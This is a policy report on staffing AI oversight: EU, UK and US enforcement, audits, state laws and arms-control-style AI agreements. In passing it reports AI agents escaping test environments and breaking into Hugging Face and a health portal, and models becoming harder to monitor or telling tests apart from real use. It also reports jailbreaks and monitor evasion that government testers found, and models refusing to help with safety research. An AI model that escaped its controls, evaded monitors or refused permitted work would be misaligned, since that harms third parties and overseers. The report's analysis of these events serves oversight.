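A senior technical grade lets an engineer earn more without managing anyone. The US government has scientific posts of this kind above its general pay scale. In Britain, the digital and data profession lets high performers earn more each year in the same role. The Foreign Office sets a minimum time that officials must stay in some posts. The Institute for Government thinks this may help explain the Foreign Office's low turnover, though diplomatic postings usually have fixed lengths anyway.

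A technical grade can also recreate the separate hierarchies that the Fulton Committee criticised, with well-paid engineers whose advice nobody has to follow. A ministry could guard against that by requiring a senior engineer to sign the technical parts of a draft and sending any written objection to the minister with the draft.

In paired drafting, a lawyer and an engineer work on the same text from the start. For example, they might be drafting a duty to retest a model after a significant update. The lawyer asks who decides what is significant. The engineer suggests covering any update that raises the model's score on a cyber-attack test by 10 points. The lawyer objects that a company would have to run the test to know whether the rule required it. So the engineer proposes a short screening test for every update, with the full evaluation required only above a set score. She adds that new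 tools should trigger the full evaluation automatically, since access to a web browser can make a model more dangerous without retraining. The lawyer then puts the scores in a schedule that the ministry can amend.

If the pair had worked in sequence, the lawyer might have received the 10-point rule as a finished instruction and drafted it faithfully. There is little direct evidence for pairing, but the research on American procurement also suggests that pairing helps, because it found that cooperation mattered more than individual skill. Pairing is hard for a small office because it occupies two people with scarce skills at once.

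Short courses are much cheaper. Peter Wallich told GovInsider that training he developed with a colleague at UK AISI had reached over 400 civil servants and that demand was high. Britain has roughly 36,000 policy officials, according to Institute for Government figures, so the course has reached about 1 percent of them at most. There is no published evaluation of what they learned. One test would be to give trained and untrained officials a draft rule with deliberate technical mistakes and count how many each group finds. A short course might teach policy officials to ask an evaluator about a claim like "refuses 99 percent of requests," but it can't make them evaluators.

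### Which official for which step?

The six steps of a rule, from defining whom it covers to imposing a consequence, need different people in charge.

| Step | Who should lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define whom the rule covers | Engineer and lawyer together | Small technical choices decide which companies have duties |
| 2. State the duty | Generalist, with a legislative drafter | How much risk to accept, and at what cost, is a political choice |
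| 3. Specify what satisfies the duty | Engineer | A test that sounds strict may be easy to pass |
| 4. Obtain evidence | Lawyer, with an engineer | The request has to be lawful, and what comes back has to be useful |
| 5. Judge the evidence | Engineer who is new to that company | A fresh evaluator has fewer loyalties and past judgements to protect |
| 6. Impose a consequence | Generalist and enforcement lawyer | Withdrawing a model may affect hospitals, trade and allied governments |

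Putting the wrong kind of official in charge of a step causes predictable problems. An engineer leading step 2 may base the duty on what the available tests can measure, and a generalist leading step 5 may be impressed by a long, well-organised safety report from a company that barely tested its model.

Generalists can lead steps 2 and 6 after a few months of learning, provided they can call on someone who knows the models. Steps 3 and 5 depend on people who have run many tests and seen how tests fail. If a ministry can offer only a few long-term technical posts with good pay and promotion, it should use them for steps 3 and 5.

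## Can governments check that companies comply, and do their findings count?

An evaluator who finds a serious flaw in a frontier model still needs someone to act on it. In the EU, the Commission can order the company to fix the flaw. In Britain and the United States, the company decides whether to fix it, unless political leaders use powers that lawmakers created for other purposes, such as export controls.

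| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it gets information and access | By legal demand, with fines for refusal | By agreement | By agreement |
| Can it have a model fixed or withdrawn? | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |
| What happens to its findings | It had announced none against a developer by early December 2026 | It publishes some, and developers report others | It stopped publishing in June 2026 |
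| Whom it answers to | The Commission | A minister | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |

### What can the EU demand?

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its newest model can't break into a company's network unaided, and the Office doubts it. The Office can start with talks, which the AI Act calls a structured dialogue. If those don't settle the matter, the European Commission can make a formal request under *Article 91* of the Act. It can ask for the documents the Act already requires the developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The developer must answer and may do so through its lawyers, but it is still responsible if they leave something out.

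The European Commission can then test the model under Article 92, either because the developer's answers were insufficient or to investigate a possible systemic risk. Its AI Office must first consult the member states' AI Board, but doesn't need the Board's approval.

If the test shows that the model can break into the network after all, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of order. The Commission can tell the developer to meet its basic duties, such as keeping documentation. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments instead, and Christoph notes that the Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter.

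The order to add safeguards thus depends on an evaluation. An office that can't run a convincing evaluation will struggle to make a developer reduce a severe risk, even if it has strong legal powers. It could still fine the developer for breaching its duties, but that would also require evidence.

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of turnover only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the same limit applies to a developer that ignores a request for information, so the fine for not responding can be as large as the fine for an unsafe model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

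For a company with 20 billion euros in yearly sales, the largest fine would be 600 million euros. If a third of those sales were in the EU, the company would lose about 1.1 billion euros in sales during two months off the EU market. The threat of withdrawal from the market may therefore matter more than the fine.

### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". It had held these for a year before its powers took effect on 2 August. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

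The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is less likely because that was a Saturday. According to the Mondaq article, one set of requests asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks.

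The Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, including the AI Act's rules on certain AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 gives makers of general-purpose models no such option, so a developer that declined because of the title could be fined.

In November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had replied and the Office was still analysing their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. By then the Office had a more urgent problem, because over the summer AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

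Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents. That may have made the inquiry sound more advanced than it was. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Office had sent its specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. She described requests for information as the first step and investigations as a possible later one.

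The questions show how little the Office knew. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Office asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case they couldn't report an incident even if the law required it.

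*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Its duties mainly concern models that a company has placed on the EU market, and losing control of a model doesn't normally count as placing it on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Act refers to risks from a model's development, which supports the Commission's case. That case is strongest where the escaped agents ran on a model that was already on sale. If the model was unreleased, a court may have to decide.

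By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or any evaluations under Article 92. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to use all the Act's powers. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

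Four months is short for the Commission, which opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Christoph notes that the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of experience in competition cases. If an AI case took as long, the model would probably be several generations old by the end.

### What happens after UK AISI finds a flaw?

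UK AISI's findings often reach the public through system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser. Its system card described seven "universal" attacks that UK AISI had found, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on many harmful subjects at once. The testers had unusually deep access, including to the reasoning of the safety monitor they were trying to evade.

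In September of that year, OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to further training of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. At about the same time, Anthropic reported that the government testers had found an attack that hid harmful exchanges in code, and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards in response instead of patching the single flaw.

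UK AISI's own *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, suggests that such work helps but doesn't solve the problem. UK AISI's testers had found universal attacks on every system they examined. But finding one for biological misuse took about seven hours on a newer model, up from ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. The developers had other reasons to improve their safeguards, so the improvement can't all be attributed to UK AISI.

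Some tests don't lead to a fix. UK AISI also tested whether models working as coding assistants would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with such research. Both models could also tell a test from real use when asked, so the test is weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

The 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models again list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. But as far as is publicly known, developers have mostly responded by changing safeguards, which usually costs them little money. No developer has publicly credited UK AISI with stopping a release.

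Suppose UK AISI found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that every available safeguard failed. Withholding the model might cost the company hundreds of millions of pounds, and a competitor might release a similar one a month later. UK AISI could warn ministers and publish its findings, but it couldn't stop the release. It would also have to consider whether the company would respond to publication by denying it early access to the next model.

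### How the US centre lost ground

The American centre has found serious flaws too. In 2025 it discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT agent. Testers who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. This kind of technical cooperation continued in 2026, while the centre's position inside the government weakened.

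In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. Chris Fall replaced him.

In May NIST announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Commerce Department then took the section about the agreements off its website without explanation. The agreements may still be in effect, since two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models.

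In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Companies may still learn what its testers find, but the public has to rely on what the companies choose to share.

The centre's tests also seem to have had little influence on the dispute over export controls on Mythos and Fable, even though its parent, the Commerce Department, imposed the controls. Transformer names the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent among those who competed for influence. Fall received a technical briefing and later met with Anthropic and other officials, but it was Wiles and Bessent who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

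This account relies partly on anonymous sources, and the test results may have influenced the decision more than those sources could see. Export controls also involve trade and diplomacy, so evaluators shouldn't have the final say. But the government never had to explain how its decision related to the tests. A legal duty to publish its reasons would have made it much easier to see whether the evidence supported the controls.

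Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been the centre's acting director. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to make sure America "continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The reported moves to bring the centre's officials closer to the White House followed.

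ABC News reported hopes that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. Those hopes have some basis, because the people who shaped the export-control decision had access to him and the testers did not. UK AISI's experience also supports them, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. But UK AISI still publishes research, so outsiders can check at least some of its advice. The US centre had no permanent director and no public reports when it moved closer to the president.

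The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the centre into law, making it harder for a president to abolish quietly. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. But those departments have their own interests too, and moving the centre would not by itself oblige anyone to act on its findings.

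### Who checks the White House Accord?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord on AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them on the same day. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

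Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
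| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

The companies may therefore have to hire auditors up to a month before they have settled the standards the auditors will check. The board committees are also supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so they may have little to review. Setting dates is still progress, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor.

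None of these milestones involves sending the audit results to the government. The companies choose the auditors, who report their findings to people the companies employ or appoint. Financial audits work partly because accountants apply common standards and because, since the Enron scandal, a US oversight board has inspected the audit firms. The accord has no equivalent of that board.

CAISSI has the most relevant expertise, but at its current size it could hardly supervise auditors at six companies while also testing new models. The Super Intelligence Force has more influence but no record of technical testing. A company that lied publicly about its compliance might still face legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers. The commission would need evidence, which an unpublished audit would not provide.

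### How would embedded evaluators work?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company and sees models while staff are still training and using them internally. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. Hungary has proposed that the EU include something similar in an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

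The idea resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of resident inspectors, who work full time at American nuclear plants. They are government employees who can enter any part of the plant and report to the regulator, which reassigns them after some years. An evaluator who is paid by the company and needs the company's permission to speak to officials would be more like an internal adviser.

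Suppose an agent escapes during a training run on a Saturday. A tester who only sees the finished model through an API won't find out unless the company reports it. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could learn of it on Monday, ask why the barriers failed and check whether the fix works. She could also compare the company's incident reports with what happened, which would help address Virkkunen's complaint that Brussels learned of some incidents from the press. But she would probably miss the escape too if the logs didn't record it.

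Placing two evaluators at each of five developers would take ten people, about a quarter of the AI Office's safety unit. They would need strong technical skills, since a company can overwhelm an inexperienced evaluator with data. They would also see trade secrets, so a developer would want strict limits on what they could repeat. But evaluators have to be able to make at least one kind of report without the company's consent, such as telling a named regulator about a serious incident. Otherwise the company could block the most important findings.

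### Could licensed private auditors do the work?

Governments that don't have enough evaluators could license private firms to audit AI companies. The draft Great American AI Act would make CAISSI the licensing body and move it out of NIST, while keeping it in the Commerce Department. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

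The California bill SB 813, as first written in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A more modest California bill, AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct.

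The attorney general's lawyers could judge whether a certifying body under SB 813 had a conflict of interest, but they would need engineers to judge whether its tests were good. A weak test would miss dangerous models and then help their makers in court. Enrolment under AB 1405 requires less expertise, but it gives the public less information, because an incompetent auditor could also complete the form.

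Auditors may report falsely when the companies they inspect choose and pay them, as a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied several hundred industrial plants that had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 percent actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

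AI audits are harder to repeat than a reading from a chimney, because the results depend on the tools and effort that go into a test. But the same safeguards should help, and checking a sample takes far fewer people than doing every audit. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests on a model and fakes the results of five. If officials repeat ten tests at random, they have a 42 percent chance of picking at least one of the fakes, and if they repeat 20, the chance is 68 percent. The officials have to be able to run the tests themselves, so a government that licenses auditors still needs its own experts, but fewer of them.

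### Who in the states can judge a report?

No American state has a testing body like UK AISI. Under state frontier AI laws, reports go instead to agencies that lawmakers created for other work.

| State | Who receives incident reports | What that agency mainly does | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | Wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters | Attorney general |
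| New York (RAISE Act) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Supervising banks and insurers | Attorney general |

In California, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office is good at coordinating a response once people know what has happened. It is less clear who there could judge whether a reported case of a model deceiving its developer was a minor fault or a sign of something worse.

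New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services already requires banks to report cyber-attacks within 72 hours, so it knows how to handle urgent technical reports and follow up on vague ones. That experience should help with incidents such as stolen model weights, but it will be less useful for judging whether an evaluation really tested a model's ability to design a pathogen.

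Illinois officials would face the same problem under SB 315. They could check whether a required document had arrived on time and covered the right subjects, but to find out whether an audit was sound, they would have to hire an evaluator, ask a university or rely on the auditor.

The states could share that cost. If California, New York and Illinois each hired four evaluators, each team would be too small to cover cyber-attacks, biology and loss of control properly. A joint team of 12 could cover all three subjects and read every report. Mostly the same companies would file in each state, so separate teams would repeat much of the work. New York could pay its share more easily, because the RAISE Act lets the department charge large developers for the costs of its new office.

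## Who could negotiate international AI terms?

No American, British or European law can limit what a laboratory in another country trains. Limiting that training would take an international agreement, and governments have not yet written one that sets a verifiable limit on frontier AI. Nuclear arms control shows how negotiators write such limits and what they need to know.

### From a short article to something inspectors can count

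The articles of New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, fit in fewer than 20 pages. A protocol of more than 150 pages defined the terms and listed what each side had to declare, and annexes added detailed procedures. Article II capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Article III counted a missile as having one warhead for each re-entry vehicle, the hard shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere.

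That counting rule took a lot of technical knowledge to write. Inspectors can't examine a warhead without learning secrets about its design, but they can count shells. The START treaty of 1991 had credited each type of missile with a set number of warheads. If a type was credited with eight, 100 missiles counted as 800 warheads even if each held only four. Under New START, they count as 400. The newer rule is more accurate, but it works only if each side lets the other's inspectors choose a missile and look under its nose. The host could put covers over the shells, so someone who knew the missiles had to make sure that one cover couldn't hide two shells.

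Bombers needed a different rule. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, but neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so counting the weapons actually on board would usually have given zero. The negotiators counted each bomber as one warhead because that was easy to check, though everyone knew it was inaccurate.

The treaty's lawyers had to define "deployed". A missile counts as deployed when it is in a launcher, unless the launcher is for tests or training, so they had to define those launchers too. When a country takes a missile out for repair, the total changes, and the country has to notify the other side within days.

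Good counting rules can't fix a treaty that covers the wrong weapons. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary responsible for arms control, objected in his Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's whole arsenal. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### What an AI annex would have to define

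Suppose two countries agree to notify each other before training any model with more than 10^26 operations, and to let each other test it. The article setting this out might be only two sentences long, but the annex would have to define at least four terms.

| Term | First attempt | How a country could get round it | What the drafters would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A processor above a certain speed | Use larger numbers of slightly slower chips | Limits based on total computing power, and a rule for new designs |
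| Cluster | At least 10,000 chips in one building | Put 6,000 in each of two buildings and link them | A test based on how the chips are connected and who controls them |
| Training run | All computation from the start of training to the end | Stop, restart and call each stage a new run | A running total that follows the model's weights from one stage to the next |
| Permitted test | An evaluation by the other side's experts | Supply a weaker version of the model | A way to confirm which model it is, a minimum number of attempts, and limits on what the experts may take home |

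American export controls show how quickly a chip definition can fail. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as its restricted A100 but had slower connections. A year later the department dropped connection speed from its definition. Under an AI treaty, two rival governments would have to agree on such a change, so they would need a standing technical commission. New START had such a commission, which could agree on some technical changes without new ratification.

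Negotiators could set the minimum cluster size by asking how long an undeclared cluster would take to reach the limit of 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days. A thousand chips would take almost eight years, so negotiators might safely ignore a site of that size. But if chips became four times faster, the same number would take only about two years.

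A definition of a training run also has to cover training that is split into stages. Five stages of 3 × 10^25 operations each stay under the limit if they are counted separately, but together they total 1.5 × 10^26, which exceeds it.

Governments may find it hardest to agree on which tests to permit. Foreign evaluators would want to test the full extent of the model's abilities, and the host would fear that they could leave with a working cyber-attack or learn the weaknesses of a model its own army uses. Covers over the re-entry vehicles solved a similar problem for missiles. In an AI equivalent, evaluators might learn only whether a score had passed an agreed limit. But then they couldn't read the model's reasoning to check whether a low score reflected a real lack of ability.

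### The decline of America's arms control agency

The United States once had an agency for this kind of work, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which President Kennedy set up in 1961. In the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025), Daryl Kimball, who runs the association, argues that without the agency the United States would not have achieved the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 or the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

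The claim is more convincing for the second treaty, because the agency's director led much of that negotiation. Averell Harriman of the State Department led the 1963 talks in Moscow, which took less than two weeks. Those talks were short partly because the treaty left out underground tests. Washington wanted seven inspections a year to tell such tests from earthquakes, and Moscow had offered no more than three. Scientists had shown which tests each side could detect from a distance, but they couldn't resolve the political disagreement over the rest.

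According to Kimball, Republicans in Congress forced the White House in 1997 to shrink the agency and fold it into the State Department. The merger took effect in 1999. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) describes what happened next.

- In 2005 the Bush administration merged the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus. A separate verification bureau also took on implementation.
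- In 2010 the Obama administration moved some of the merged bureau's offices into the verification bureau and gave it responsibility for arms control. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed combining arms control and verification.
- In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio planned to merge the two bureaus again, under one assistant secretary instead of two.

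Rose Gottemoeller led the New START negotiations as head of the verification bureau. Negotiators who also have to check a treaty will notice a vague clause while there is still time to fix it. But officials who spent a year negotiating a treaty may be reluctant to report that the other side is breaking it.

Rubio's merger took effect in July 2025, the same month the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees. The losses included specialists in verification, multilateral nuclear affairs and cyber diplomacy. Kimball reported that current and former officials had warned the merger would reduce the government's capacity. They said fewer senior people would have time for arms control, and that cuts and retirements could remove the experts decision-makers relied on. Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected to the dismissals, mainly because American diplomacy was shrinking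 during several wars.

DiNanno defended the merger to senators in March 2026. He said that the two old bureaus were often at odds, and that the merged Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation had brought one civil nuclear agreement into force and finished negotiating five more in just over six months. He also cited an American inspection of a Chinese research station in Antarctica for compliance with the Antarctic Treaty, the first at that station since 2012.

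Those results show that the department can still negotiate and inspect, but they are weaker evidence that it could write an AI annex. American law already prescribes many of the terms of a civil nuclear agreement, and the partner usually wants American technology. A rival asked to declare its largest computer clusters has much more reason to resist. DiNanno also gave no figures for how many verification specialists remained.

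His portfolio now includes a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which deals with malicious uses of AI. Its tasks are to promote American AI security as an international standard and to penalize adversaries who misuse AI systems. Staff hired for that work would learn a lot about Chinese AI but might get little practice writing rules that China would accept.

### Do missing experts change the outcome?

The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, barred both countries from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it didn't define "heavy". The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried six warheads. The next agreement, signed in 1979, defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the SS-19, so the SS-19 still counted as light.

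The American delegation's experts understood missiles well enough to see this loophole, and the delegation asked for a definition to close it. Moscow refused, and Washington issued its own definition, which bound nobody else.

More recently, Kelsey Davenport, director of non-proliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, concluded that the U.S. team was not ready for nuclear talks with Iran (Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*). Her organisation campaigns for negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, so it has an interest in showing that expertise matters.

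The public record of the 2025 talks supports part of her criticism. Steve Witkoff, a former property developer, led the American side. In April he told Fox News that Iran didn't need to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 percent, and the next day he wrote that Iran must eliminate its enrichment programme. For the 2015 nuclear agreement, by contrast, President Obama sent his energy secretary, the nuclear physicist Ernest Moniz, to negotiate with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

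The 2015 text shows why that knowledge mattered. It limited Iran to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes through centrifuges, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the gas by weight, so the limit came to roughly 203 kilograms of uranium. If the negotiators had written "300 kilograms of uranium" instead, Iran could have kept almost 50 percent more.

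But poor preparation doesn't explain why the 2025 talks failed. Witkoff's two statements may reflect a dispute within the administration over what to demand, and he reportedly had a technical team of mostly career officials. Iran insisted on enriching uranium, and Washington came to reject any enrichment. Israel then attacked Iran two days before the next planned round. A better team might have found a compromise on enrichment, but only if both governments had wanted one. DiNanno made a similar point about arms control with other nuclear powers when he told the Senate that the United States needed "active and willing partners".

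Experts therefore seem to matter most once leaders want a deal. They can then tell leaders which terms can be verified and keep mistakes out of the text.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI?

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer discussed AI in New York with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and chief trade negotiator Li Chenggang. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of national-security incidents involving AI. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

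Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed a continuing dialogue and an incident channel later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a meeting of the dialogue by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a round in November.

The incident channel would need definitions much like those in a treaty annex. The September announcement did not define which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, and it gave no starting date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

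Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal. That breach would probably meet neither test, because it happened in a third country and there is no sign that it caused harm on the scale Chan described.

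Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and would probably need dedicated technical staff for the channel. Keeping one qualified person on duty at all hours takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. The State Department has run a similar round-the-clock centre since 1988 to exchange nuclear notifications with Moscow.

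### Did the November exchange happen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

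The working-level dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the session took place. The presidents' conversation put AI on the agenda in November, but officials who could define an incident would still need to meet.

The main result that Washington claimed from Shenzhen leaves much work to do. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first describes an agreement that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then refers to "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone's choice of route, while the second might not cover its choice of target. Neither specifies whether a person must approve each strike or only switch the system on. President Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer statement in 2024,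 when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Who is at the table?

The four named negotiators in September were finance and trade specialists. None came from DiNanno's bureaus or from CAISSI, the American testing centre. The White House had not specified which agencies would run the incident channel, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

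Bessent and He can speak for their presidents, unlike a chip engineer. Technology and foreign policy officials led the 2024 meeting in Geneva, which produced no joint commitment. So it makes sense for senior political figures to lead, as long as specialists draft the terms. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That discussion would need people who have run such tests.

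Holding the dialogue within trade talks could also expose it to disputes over chip exports. Advanced chips are probably the easiest thing for an AI agreement to count, but Greer said that export controls were not on the AI agenda in September. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. China has stopped security talks over other disputes before, suspending nuclear arms control discussions with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

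### What could China, Britain and the EU contribute?

China's diplomats have long experience of multilateral arms control, and the country accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But China has never agreed to a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, so its officials have less practice than the Americans or Russians with counting rules like New START's. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told leaders in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. For now, his opposition makes direct talks more promising than a global treaty.

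Britain could contribute people from both fields that an AI annex would need. UK AISI knows how to test models and how developers' safeguards fail. British nuclear scientists have worked with Norway since 2007 on ways to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, which is close to the problem of testing a rival's model. Britain also persuaded the United States and China to sign the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, although the declaration contained no checkable limits.

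The EU's advantage is in drafting. An EU diplomat, Helga Schmid, helped steer the text of the 2015 Iran agreement, which ran to 159 pages with its annexes. The Commission's 2026 rules on testing models already cover matters such as access to weights and the company's logs, and the Commission could help negotiators adapt some of that wording to define a permitted test. But the AI Act excludes military and national-security uses, and member states keep control of most foreign and defence policy, so the Commission couldn't commit Europe's armies to keeping a person in charge of an AI weapon.

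## What staff would it take to verify an international AI agreement?

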